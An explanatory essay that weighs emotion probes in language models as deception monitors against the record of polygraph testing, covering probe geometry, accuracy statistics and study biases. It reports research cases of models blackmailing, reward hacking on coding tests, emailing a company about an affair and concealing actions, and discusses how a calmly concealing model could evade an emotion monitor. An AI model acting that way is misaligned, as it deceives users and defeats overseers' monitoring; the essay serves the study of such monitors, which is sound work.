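# Can emotion probes serve as reliable deception monitors for AI?

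## What polygraphs and emotion probes measure

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure, pulse and skin conductance while the person answers questions. An examiner then uses the recording to judge whether the answers are truthful. An emotion probe takes numbers that a large language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, computes internally and turns them into a score for an emotion concept such as "desperate" or "calm". Some AI safety researchers hope that a rising score could warn people that a model is about to cheat or deceive. Polygraph examiners make roughly the same inference from signs of emotion to honesty, and psychologists have been testing their version of it for decades.

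In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, built probes for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suggested that these "could potentially be deployed as real-time monitors". A high reading for desperation or anger while the model was working could trigger closer scrutiny of its output, human review, or a step to calm its internal state. They suggested this because the model blackmailed and cheated more often when they artificially strengthened "desperate".

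This idea is more modest than a lie detector, since a high reading would only prompt an inquiry. The researchers gave it a single paragraph, with no threshold or error rate. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of polygraph testing, many polygraph examiners likewise treat a strong reaction as grounds for further questioning and not necessarily as a sign of deception.

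### The polygraph and its questions

A polygraph measures physiological arousal. It does not detect lies, and practitioners do not claim that it does. The National Research Council set out the steps that one common theory of polygraph testing relies on: lying causes psychological arousal, which causes physiological arousal; sensors record the physiological arousal; and an examiner or a computer turns the recording into a score and the score into a verdict. The verdict can be no more reliable than the least reliable of these steps.

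People also differ in their resting physiology and in how strongly they react to anything. The National Research Council noted that the absolute size of someone's reaction to a question therefore cannot show whether the answer was true. Examiners instead compare the same person's reactions to different questions, and the main test formats differ in what they compare.

In the comparison question test, the examiner mixes questions about the crime ("Did you rob the bank on Friday?") with vaguer ones about past conduct ("Have you ever stolen anything?"). The examiner interviews the person beforehand so that even an innocent person will answer "no" to the vague question, probably falsely, and will worry about it. In theory, an innocent person reacts at least as strongly to the vague question as to the one about the bank, while the robber reacts more strongly to the one about the bank. To score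 the test, the examiner compares the reactions on each bodily measure, gives each comparison a number from +3 to −3, and adds the numbers up. A total beyond one cut-off counts as deceptive, a total beyond the other as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive. The National Research Council stressed that these cut-offs are policy choices, which a polygraph program could set differently. According to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), a later update of the Council's review, the Council found that the test performs better than chance but that its error rate is unknown.

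In a concealed information test, by contrast, the examiner asks about a detail that only the investigators and someone involved in the crime would know, and offers several answers. In the National Research Council's burglary example, the examiner asks whether the place of entry was the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony, or a room on the second floor. The examinee denies all knowledge. When the examinee reacts most strongly to the true answer on several such questions, the examiner concludes that they recognise the details. If the five options for each question sound equally plausible, someone who knows nothing has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the true one, and a 1 in 625 chance of doing so on four such questions in a row.

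This format tests for knowledge, so an innocent witness could fail it. It also requires an examiner who already knows the details of a specific event, which rules it out for routine employee screening. Someone monitoring a deployed AI model, like an employee screener, usually has no known event to ask about. The monitor Anthropic's researchers describe involves no questions, so it also lacks the built-in comparison that both polygraph formats depend on.

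### How an emotion score comes about

The developer of a language model can read every number the model computes. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in that space, and the more a passage involves a concept, the further the arrow tends to point in that concept's direction. A probe is a small formula or classifier that turns the activations into a score for one property.

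To find the direction for each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and 100 story topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through the character's behaviour, speech and circumstances. They then recorded the model's activations on every story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

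Write m(e) for the average over the 1,200 stories about emotion e, and M for the average of m(e) across all 171 emotions. The raw emotion vector is

v(e) = m(e) − M

The subtraction cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about people with problems. One more step removes other clutter. The researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions u₁, u₂, … along which its activations varied there, taking enough of them to cover half of the variance. They then deleted each emotion vector's share of those directions:

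v′(e) = v(e) − Σᵢ (v(e) · uᵢ) uᵢ

The score for a token with activations h is the length of h's shadow on the cleaned vector:

score(e) = h · v′(e) / ‖v′(e)‖

If activations had two dimensions instead of thousands and an emotion vector pointed along (0.6, 0.8), activations of (3, 4) would score 5 and activations of (4, −3) would score 0. The raw score means little by itself. For some analyses, the researchers converted it to standard deviations from the average over more than 6,000 test transcripts, so a "high" score is high relative to a chosen set of transcripts.

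An emotion probe probably picks up a mixture of emotional vocabulary and the model's interpretation of the situation. In one test, a user says they feel great and have just taken Tylenol for pain. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" reading in the model's later layers, although only one digit had changed and the user sounded cheerful. That result is hard to explain by word lists alone, but vocabulary does account for a good part of the evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a rerun of the story protocol with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. These recovered much of the same emotional information, even with the emotion words banned from the stories, because a story about a desperate man is full of words that tend to occur near "desperate". The static vectors for the emotion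 words alone, without the stories, recovered most of that information. Directions made by averaging the static vectors of the stories' words did reliably better, by 6 to 28 percentage points of accuracy.

The score also doesn't show whose emotion it reflects. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, a fictional character and the AI assistant, and that they track whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text. They did not find a lasting mood in the assistant. A user who writes about an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment will raise the "desperate" score even if the assistant is doing nothing wrong. Measuring at the last token before the assistant's reply helps somewhat, because scores there correlated at 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

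Emotion probes seem to track valence (how pleasant an emotion is) more closely than arousal (how intense it is), whereas polygraph theory relies on arousal. When the Anthropic team analyzed how its 171 vectors differ, the largest dimension of variation had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the next had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. In two smaller open models, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, but arousal correlations that never exceeded 0.45 and fell below 0.21 with one of the two sets of stories. Emotion probes also give fear, anger and excitement separate scores, though all three can look much the same on a polygraph chart.

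### Desperation and urgency

None of the 171 words behind Anthropic's emotion vectors names urgency, though time pressure is an obvious thing to monitor in a model. The closest is "desperate", although nobody built that vector to detect urgency. The researchers multiplied each vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words, which shows which words the vector makes more likely. The top five for "desperate" included "urgent" and "bankrupt", while "urgent" was among the words that "proud" made least likely. The "desperate" reading also rose in a long coding session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and still had work to do.

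In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) later used nearly the same method to build a rival candidate, a direction they call task badness. They had three open models write 1,774 short narratives about 50 tasks, from fixing software to getting a soufflé to rise, with the task going well in some and badly in others. They told the models to avoid emotional words and never to state how the task was going. The direction is the average activation for stories where the task went badly minus the average for stories where it went well, again with the neutral components removed.

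To check the direction, the researchers showed the models a message saying that a fix had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The reading rose with N, levelling off at around ten failures, but showed no comparable rise with M. About a third of the direction (34% of its squared length) lies within the space of 53 ordinary emotion vectors, where it most resembles "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated". The rest seems to concern the state of the work, although the researchers caution that it may also contain unrelated material. A monitor for "pressure" could reasonably use either direction, but the two would sometimes give different readings.

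### Lying, cheating and recklessness

Researchers train emotion probes on stories about feelings, with no labelled lies. They train deception probes to score dishonesty itself, using examples labelled honest or dishonest. They have also trained probes on finer categories. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* describes probes for 18 indicators of misaligned thinking across behaviours such as strategic deception and self-preservation.

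The emotion probe is more like the polygraph, since both need a theory to connect the reading to the misconduct. It is appealing because it might give a warning before the act, and might work for kinds of misconduct of which nobody has collected examples. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether internal readings predict a harmful act before the model produces it or merely describe the situation. For the three methods they tried, including emotion vectors, they found that the readings described the situation and did not predict the act.

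Studies of emotion probes also differ in what they count as misconduct, and much of it isn't lying. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to mislead, while reward hacking means passing a task's test with a shortcut that doesn't do what the task asked. In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, the model had to add up lists of numbers faster than honest code could manage. It wrote code that checked whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, applied a formula to the whole list. This is reward hacking even if the model explains the shortcut, but it becomes deception if the model tells its user that the function works for any list. In one run where the researchers had suppressed "calm", the model noted that its code checked only the first 100 numbers.

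Reckless action also differs from deception. The same researchers gave the model a chance to blackmail an executive over an affair, and in some runs it emailed the whole company about the affair instead. This was not graded as blackmail because the model had given up its leverage, and telling everyone is nearly the opposite of concealment. A probe that warns of all these behaviours would be useful, but evidence that the "desperate" reading rises before a model cheats on a coding test does not yet show that it rises before a lie.

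### Measuring accuracy

Any accuracy figure depends on what counts as a hit. When the US Department of Energy began screening employees by polygraph, 85 of the first 2,000 people tested showed significant reactions and then gained clearance after admitting minor security lapses. The National Research Council pointed out that these 85 results are all false alarms if the test is meant to find serious breaches, but all successes if it is meant to find any lapse. Researchers who score an emotion probe against "misbehaviour" also have to choose how serious the misbehaviour must be to count.

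Once the target is fixed, a table of counts gives the basic measures. The proportions here come from a hypothetical test that the Council used as an illustration:

| | Deceptive cases | Honest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of deceptive cases that the test flags, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, here 12%. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, about 4.2: a flag is 4.2 times as likely in a deceptive case as in an honest one. (To get from there to the chance that a particular flagged case is deceptive, one also needs the base rate, the share of all cases that are deceptive, and Bayes' rule.)

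All three numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the test flags a case. With a lower threshold, the same hypothetical test would catch 88% of the deceptive cases but also flag 50% of the honest ones, and the likelihood ratio would drop to about 1.8. To describe a test without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The test in the table has an AUROC of 0.8, whichever threshold is used.

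Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report a similar figure, an AUROC of 0.77. They took 48 runs in which the model Qwen3.6-27B cheated on an impossible coding task and 48 in which it did not. They measured how much task badness had risen just before the cheating began, or at a matching point in the honest runs, compared with ten to twenty turns earlier. They compared readings within each run, much as a polygraph examiner compares readings within one person, because no fixed level separated the cheating runs from the honest ones. Of the 2,304 possible pairs of one cheating and one honest run, the cheating run showed the larger rise in about 1,770. The number of honest runs a monitor would flag depends on the threshold its operator sets, so it can't be determined from the AUROC alone.

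## Why arousal and lying can come apart

Polygraph examiners infer arousal from the pen's movement, an emotion from the arousal, and a lie from the emotion. Any of these inferences can be wrong. Truthful people also get frightened, some liars feel very little, and the same fear can affect one person's pulse strongly and another's hardly at all.

### Why a lie might move the pen

The oldest explanation for arousal during lying is fear. In 1917 the psychologist William Marston found that people's blood pressure rose when they lied, and described the underlying state as fear. In a later version, known as psychological set theory, people react when they lie because they expect serious consequences if the lie fails. The theory therefore predicts bigger reactions in real interrogations than in laboratory games. But truthful suspects also face serious consequences if the examiner doesn't believe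 them. The National Research Council thought it plausible that people who believe they might be wrongly accused would show "large and repeatable physiological responses" like a liar's, in which case asking the question again wouldn't expose the mistake.

According to conflict theory, when someone has a reason to deny the truth, that reason conflicts with their habit of answering questions straightforwardly, and the conflict produces a larger reaction than either would alone. But people in experiments also reacted when they gave no spoken answer, which is hard to explain if the conflict is about what to say. A truthful person at odds with a persistent examiner may also feel conflict.

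According to conditioned response theory, people learn as they grow up to associate lying with an unpleasant emotion, or a criminal associates the details of the crime with the shock of committing it. Questions about the crime then bring the emotion back. Questions about a violent crime could also bring back emotion in a victim or an innocent witness, who may react strongly while telling the truth. A lie about something trivial might produce a much smaller reaction.

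Orienting theory concerns the response that makes someone at a noisy party turn round on hearing their own name. The theory involves neither fear nor lying. Things that matter to a person trigger this response whether or not the person says anything about them. In the card test, someone picks a card, and the examiner then goes through a set that includes it. The chosen card produces a distinctive reaction when the person denies having picked any of the cards. It also does so when the person claims to have picked them all, even though it is then the only card they are telling the truth about.

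Orienting theory therefore suits the concealed information test, which looks for recognition, but mistakes are still possible. In one of the Council's examples, a murderer used a nickel-plated revolver, and an innocent suspect owns an unregistered pistol of another kind. Questions about handguns in general might make that suspect react.

Some polygraph programs have also used orienting theory to defend comparison question tests, including the test that the US Department of Energy used for security screening. The Council did not take this defence very seriously, because examiners' procedures contradict it. Examiners review the questions with the examinee beforehand, which should weaken an orienting response, and they deliberately make the comparison questions provocative.

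### From emotion to chart to verdict

Even if lying always caused fear, a polygraph chart would be an imperfect record of it. Early polygraph researchers assumed that emotion activates the whole body at once, in a "fight-or-flight" reaction. Later physiologists found that the body's signals are only weakly correlated and sometimes move in opposite directions, as when heart rate falls and skin conductance rises during some tasks. The same stressor can also affect people very differently. So many things change skin conductance that it is difficult to trace a change to any one psychological cause. People can easily control their breathing, and changing it can alter heart rate and skin conductance as well.

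Comparing one person's reactions to different questions accounts for people who react strongly to everything, but not for questions that are more alarming than others. "Have you committed espionage?" may worry an innocent weapons scientist more than "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" The Council found no independent evidence from mock-crime studies that the questions had the emotional effects the theory requires, on either liars or truthful people.

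The examiner can also affect the result. An examiner who suspects someone may become more hostile when asking the questions that matter, and the examinee may react to the hostility. The Council also cited experiments in which members of racially stigmatised groups showed larger rises in blood pressure during difficult tests, in settings where negative stereotypes were likely. It suggested that similar reactions could cause more false positives for these groups in polygraph tests, though few studies had examined this directly.

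The Council concluded that "there is no unique physiological response that indicates deception". A 2018 article from the Society for Psychophysiological Research likewise reports little evidence of bodily activity distinctive to lying, although it credits the comparison question test with helping to solve many crimes. The Council expected polygraphs to have some diagnostic value, at least with people who know little about them, but it saw serious limits on their accuracy that it did not expect better sensors or scoring to remove. It said the same limits apply to most proposed alternatives, including measures of brain activity, because these also assume that people with something to hide will respond differently.

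The Council was harsher about the research, which had mostly adjusted question formats and scoring. It found no studies that tested the rival theories against each other. It blamed the way the work was organised and funded, mainly through law enforcement and security agencies that already believed in the polygraph, rather than the individual researchers. In 1917, a critic of Marston had complained that bodily changes show there is "something doing", but not what kind of activity it is. The Council thought that this kind of objection still stood in 2003.

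### The defenders' answer

Polygraph examiners have replies to this, and they no longer need to claim that lying produces a distinctive reaction. The American Polygraph Association's *Terminology Reference* (2022) attributes larger reactions to stimuli that are more salient to the examinee for emotional, cognitive or conditioned reasons. Salience explains the card test better than fear does. But a question can be salient to someone because they committed the crime, witnessed it, or expect to go to prison for something they didn't do. The salience account therefore doesn't explain why liars should react more strongly than frightened truthful people.

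The other reply is statistical. *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, a review that the same association published, describes the polygraph as a probabilistic test, which is useful when nobody can directly observe what is being tested for. On this view, the test can work even if the theory behind it is incomplete, as long as liars react more often than truthful people. The review gives a mean accuracy of 0.89 for tests about specific events.

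This argument is reasonable, and the Council accepted part of it. It agreed that an imperfect test can be useful, and that some psychological tests with little theory behind them deserve confidence because they have a long record of success with the kind of people who take them. Security screening has no such record, because researchers can't assemble a large group of known spies to test. Theory matters most in that situation, because it is the only guide to whether accuracy measured on students in a mock crime will hold for a trained spy. Monitoring a new AI model poses a similar problem, because the evidence will come from older models and staged tasks.

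### The same chain in a language model

Using an emotion probe to detect deception depends on a chain of steps. A model that is about to deceive must be in a situation that human writing connects with an emotion such as desperation, the model's activations must represent that emotion, the probe must turn those activations into a high score, and someone must read the score as a warning. The measurement is much better than a polygraph's because a developer can record the activations exactly instead of inferring them from sweat. The steps before and after the measurement are doubtful.

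The direction of causation also differs. In most polygraph theories, the lie causes the emotion, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues caused more blackmail and cheating by strengthening "desperate" in the model. This gives emotion probes support that polygraphs lack, because it shows that what the probes measure can affect the misconduct, but it doesn't make the reading a good alarm. Tiredness causes car crashes, yet an alarm for tiredness would mostly go off for drivers who weren't about to crash.

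A polygraph measures one person, but an emotion score may reflect the user, the assistant or a fictional character. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the assistant's. In one, the user says that AI makes them nervous; in another, they say they've put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Emotion scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores just before the assistant's reply. The "loving" score was higher just before the reply in all eight cases, apparently because the model was about to write something caring.

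That low correlation is another reason to read the scores just before the assistant's reply, although eight prompts is a small sample. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of this research, that the Anthropic team also found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. Neither set is specific to the assistant, so an assistant writing a frightened character's lines could produce a high fear score without deceiving anyone.

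Some context carries over even without a lasting mood in the assistant. When a user said that their marriage had been "hard" or "good" lately and then described an anniversary party in identical words, the "happy" reading in the model's later layers still differed during the description of the party. But Sofroniew and colleagues interpreted even these readings as the emotional content of the present or upcoming text, not as an underlying state of the assistant. The model can still track how a character feels by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

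A person who tells a soothing lie may have a racing pulse throughout. But if a model's emotion readings follow the text it is about to write, a soothing lie might come with a calm reading. To find signs of trouble, an operator would have to look at the whole conversation, including any reasoning before the lie, and would then pick up more emotions that belong to other people and topics.

Honest behaviour can produce high readings too. In the Tylenol example, the "terrified" score was also raised just before the reply, when the model was probably preparing to warn the user about the overdose. Its position was similar to that of the innocent witness who reacts to questions about a violent crime.

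### Does the model have an emotion at all?

Some critics doubt that the vectors these probes read are emotional states at all. In people, emotions change how the mind and body work. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the Anthropic results show nothing like this reorganisation, and that the vectors may simply be semantic representations, such as the model's knowledge of what "desperate" means. They add that brain-imaging studies have not found one consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a neat, stable vector for fear is a reason to suspect that it represents the concept of fear rather than a state of fear.

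Their point about reorganisation rests mainly on the fact that every pass through a language model has the same fixed structure. They did not test whether emotion vectors change what the model attends to. Williams makes the more cautious criticism that the existing experiments don't separate states that function like good or bad feelings from preferences, value judgements, role-play, or the model's beliefs about how somebody else feels.

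A monitor doesn't need the model to feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same argument about explaining behaviour in general, saying that the vectors are worth studying because they influence what the model does. But the distinction between feeling an emotion and representing its concept still affects false alarms. If the "desperate" vector represents the model's concept of desperation, it should be active whenever desperation is relevant, including when the model is helping a desperate user or summarising a novel about desperate people.

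### Valence and arousal

Researchers could try to build something close to a polygraph by measuring only the arousal dimension of a model's emotion vectors. How well it could work depends on how reliably they can find that dimension.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the valence dimension accounted for 26% of the variation among the vectors and ran roughly from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The arousal dimension accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. The comparison with human ratings used the 45 emotions that a study of people had also covered. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement surprising, and expected even a simple method of representing word meanings to produce a similar one.

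*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) supports that expectation. It repeats the analysis on the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. With a new set of stories as large as the original, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72, and this held at different depths in the network and with smaller sets of emotions. Arousal reached 0.67, but only in the late layers and with all 171 emotions, so the study does not count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement, except for arousal, was already present in the model's starting representation of each word, before it had processed any context.

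*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used the models' own ratings of emotion words and found the same imbalance. A single direction captured valence with a correlation as high as 0.89, while arousal was spread over several lesser directions. The emotions still formed a rough circle when plotted on both dimensions, as they do in human psychology.

The layers where valence appears also differ between models. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the valence pattern in Apertus-8B is almost absent from the first half of the network, then appears quite suddenly. In Gemma-4-E4B it is strong early, but with one of the two sets of stories it almost vanishes by layer 18 of 42. An operator can't assume that a layer that works in one model will work in another.

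Emotion probes do better at telling pleasant from unpleasant (valence), but there is no obvious reason why a deceptive plan should be unpleasant. It might come with confidence or excitement. Even the link between valence and what a model prefers is unsettled. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, how much the model favoured an activity correlated with its "blissful" score at 0.71 and its "hostile" score at −0.74. For later models, Anthropic reported that emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22).

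### Emotions or situations?

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, took those later figures from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical report on the model. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) gives two explanations for what emotion vectors measure. The first is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and cause its behaviour. The second is that the model represents its situation, including how constrained it is, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many options remain and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector for "desperate" picks up part of "few options left and time running out". On this second explanation, the emotion vector is only a proxy for the model's representation of its situation.

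The geometry shows how a proxy could miss something. Any activation vector h can be split into two parts,

h = p + r

where p lies in the space that the emotion vectors span and r is perpendicular to all of them. Every emotion score depends on p alone, because r · v′(e) = 0 for every emotion e. The 171 vectors sum to zero by construction, so they span at most 170 dimensions out of thousands. That doesn't prove that r contains anything important, since a few dimensions can hold much of the relevant information. But if a model's representation of "hide this from the user" lies in r, no combination of emotion scores will reveal it.

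The two explanations lead to different advice for monitoring. If functional emotions drive misconduct, it makes sense to watch for desperation and try to keep the model calm. If representations of the situation drive it, an emotion monitor should work in situations that people would describe emotionally, such as repeated failure before a deadline, but it could miss a model that is calmly concealing its misconduct. Making the model calmer might then change its tone without changing its conduct.

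Peiris favours the situational explanation, and the main evidence for it is that different kinds of misconduct come with different emotional patterns. In the system card, desperation rose before reward hacking, whereas positive emotions accompanied destructive actions. But different emotions could also lead to different misdeeds, as they do in people. Peiris replies that this makes the emotional explanation very hard to refute. That's fair, but the situational explanation has the same weakness, because almost any pattern of readings can be matched to some description of a situation after the fact.

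It's also not clear that representing a situation and being a functional emotion are alternatives. Goldenberg and Gross describe human emotions as arising from an appraisal of whether a situation is new, whether it matters, and whether one can control it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, similarly treats emotions as compressed summaries of an organism's situation that influence everything it does. If that is right, finding that the "desperate" vector represents a situation would not rule out that it is a functional emotion. It would still be an open question whether emotion probes miss the information that matters for deception.

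To test this narrower question, Peiris suggested running the emotion probes on two episodes from the system card in which the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic reported no emotion readings for these episodes, but it did report the activity of sparse autoencoder features, which researchers find by splitting a model's activations into many separately interpretable parts. Some of these features concerned concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion scores stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the important information lies outside the emotion vectors. The emotional account remains viable if the two move together.

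Peiris also suggested the reverse check of looking at sparse autoencoder features in the episodes where desperation rose before reward hacking. If the hacking features become active before desperation does, or at the same moment, desperation would look more like a by-product than a cause. A third check needs no new episodes and involves calculating how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors. For one feature, concerning unsafe and risky code, the system card reports a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the ten nearest emotion vectors, so any one of them accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. A similarity of 0.13 is still above chance, since two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of around 0.01.

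These tests would be informative, but two episodes alone can't settle much. A flat emotion score might mean that the researchers had chosen the wrong layer or the wrong moment. A change in the score during concealment wouldn't show that it could distinguish concealment from everything else that changes it.

### Evidence since Peiris's proposal

Later experiments are relevant to the question, but they are not the test that Peiris described. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their task badness direction into an emotional part and the rest, and tested how well each distinguished Qwen's cheating runs from the others. The emotional part had an AUROC of 0.80 and the rest had 0.75, with the whole direction's AUROC between the two.

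This result gives some support to each explanation. There is a useful signal outside the emotion vectors, as we would expect from the situational account. But the emotional part did at least as well as the rest, and subtracting it from the activations changed cheating more. With 48 runs of each kind, the gap between 0.80 and 0.75 is too small to support a firm conclusion. The experiment also covered cheating on impossible coding tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is hiding something it has already done, which is the case where Peiris expected emotion probes to fail.

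Fomin, David and LeVi found that internal readings described the situation but did not predict the harmful act, which fits the situational account better. This result is worse for monitoring than Peiris's argument requires, because a monitor could still work using a proxy that predicted the act.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also found many runs that resemble the truthful suspect who fears disbelief. In Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level of task badness at which the cheating runs cheated. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the reading separated cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures. Honest failure and cheating both happen on hard tasks, so the reading may mostly reflect how hard the task is.

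### What a reading does to the odds

The Council warned against confusing two probabilities, the chance of a reaction given that someone is lying and the chance that someone is lying given a reaction. Experiments usually measure the chance of a reaction, while an examiner or an AI monitor needs to know the chance of a lie. The likelihood ratio connects them:

odds of deception after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

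Suppose a model is deceptive on 100 out of 1,000 hard tasks, and a probe fires on 60% of the deceptive tasks and 40% of the honest ones, for a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The probe then flags 60 deceptive tasks and 360 honest ones. A flag raises the probability of deception from 10% to about 14%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 7%. The probe provides some evidence, but an operator who trusted it would be wrong about six flags out of seven.

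The same probe could look much better in a badly designed study. If it fires on only 5% of easy, honest tasks, and researchers compare those with the deceptive hard tasks, where it fires 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the probe's ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones. To find out whether a probe detects deception, researchers need honest cases that are just as difficult, frustrating or frightening as the deceptive ones.

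Taking more readings reduces random error but doesn't correct an error with a consistent cause, as the Council noted about polygraphs. Five independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together give a ratio of about 7.6. But readings from one task are unlikely to be independent, because the difficulty that produced a false alarm at one step will usually still be there at the next.

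## Laboratory and field studies of polygraph accuracy

To measure the accuracy of a polygraph test, researchers need people they know are lying and people they know are telling the truth. They can stage a crime and assign the roles themselves, or search police files for real cases in which the truth came out later. Most published studies use staged crimes.

### A staged theft

In a typical experiment, the researcher has half of the volunteers steal something, such as $20 from a drawer in a room they aren't supposed to enter, while the other half steal nothing. Everyone then denies the theft to a polygraph examiner who doesn't know which volunteers stole, and anyone who passes the test gets a bonus. Afterwards, the researcher compares the examiner's verdicts with the list of thieves.

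Honts and Reavy, in *The comparison question polygraph test*, describe an experiment with 250 paid participants whose median age was 30. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which differed in whether the participants were guilty and in how the examiner ran the test. Some participants got the usual vague questions about past misconduct. Others got a "directed lie" version, in which the examiner tells the person to lie in answer to a question such as "Have you ever told even one lie?" An experienced examiner scored the charts without knowing who was in which group.

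When a laboratory study randomly assigns some participants to commit a theft and lie about it, any difference between their polygraph charts and the other participants' must come from the theft and the lie, or from chance. The researcher also knows the truth about every participant, even when the examiner gets it wrong. Studies based on police files lack random assignment, and their researchers don't know the truth about every suspect.

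The psychologist William Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, argues that mock crimes are too unlike real life to show how the test works on real suspects. Volunteers don't go to prison for failing, so an innocent volunteer has little reason to fear a question about a pretend theft. The same volunteer may well be uncomfortable with a comparison question about having hurt someone for revenge, and so reacts more strongly to it, as the test requires of innocent people. An innocent suspect in a real case has far more reason to fear the question about the crime. Guilty volunteers may also be easier to catch than real criminals, because the examiner tests them straight away, before repeated denials have dulled their reactions.

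Higher stakes could also help the examiner, if they make guilty people react more strongly. The National Research Council considered both possibilities and found too little data to choose between them. Only one of the laboratory experiments it reviewed had stakes that mattered to people's lives outside the polygraph room, and that experiment was too small to be useful. Researchers can raise the stakes somewhat, as they did at a prison in British Columbia by offering a $20 bonus for passing to inmates who earned 75 cents a day. But losing even a big bonus is not much like losing a career or going to jail.

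Many of the other volunteers were military trainees or university students, usually in psychology. The Council didn't know how their reactions compare with those of the national security employees whom agencies want to screen, though it had no particular reason to think the trainees and students were unusually easy or hard to test.

### Confessions as the truth

For a field study, researchers usually start with police polygraph cases in which someone confessed. The confession identifies the guilty person and clears the other suspects. An examiner who knows nothing about the cases then rescores the charts, and the researchers count how often the scores agree with the confessions. These suspects had a lot to lose, so field studies avoid the main weakness of mock crimes, which is their low stakes.

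Unfortunately, the confessions depend partly on the test. Police often confront a suspect who has failed and press for a confession, while a suspect who passes may just go home. The National Research Council showed what this can do with an imaginary city in which the test catches two-thirds of guilty suspects, and guilty suspects who fail are three times as likely to confess as those who pass:

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
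|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Guilty suspects who confess | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The test's true sensitivity is 200 out of 300, or 67%. But researchers who rely on confessions see only the bottom row, where 60 of 70 guilty suspects failed, so they report a sensitivity of 86%. Their study leaves out 90 of the 100 guilty people whom the test missed.

If s is the true sensitivity, and failing makes a guilty suspect r times as likely to confess, then

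apparent sensitivity = s·r / (s·r + 1 − s)

Field studies that rely on confessions to confirm guilt can overstate the polygraph's accuracy if guilty suspects who fail the test are more likely to confess than those who pass. If they are 10 times as likely to confess, a test that catches half of the guilty will seem to catch 91% of them. The bias disappears only if both groups are equally likely to confess. These studies can also miss errors about innocent people. An innocent suspect who fails usually won't confess, and the police may stop looking for the real culprit, so the error may never be discovered.

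Rescoring the charts blind keeps the second examiner from being swayed by the facts of the case, but it doesn't correct for a sample made up mostly of cases that the first examiner got right. Examiners tend to score the same chart alike, so the second examiner will get most of those cases right too. Iacono cites 267 Canadian police charts for which the reliability between original and blind scores was 0.93.

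Iacono had earlier illustrated this argument with an extreme case, an imaginary polygraph that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Police use it on 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect. They test one of the two at random, and test the other only if the first one passes. One in five guilty suspects who fail will confess, and nobody else does. As a result, 300 guilty suspects fail and 60 of them confess. In 20 of those 60 cases, the police had already tested the innocent suspect, who passed, so the confession confirms that result too. A researcher would therefore collect 80 charts with confirmed answers, find that the test result was correct in all of them, and report an accuracy of 100%.

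Charles Honts and Steven Thurber, who defend the test, criticize this thought experiment in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They say that police often test the remaining suspects after one fails, that guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, and that detectives have other evidence. They also call the 20% confession rate arbitrary because more than 90% of failed tests in one US Defense Department program led to relevant admissions.

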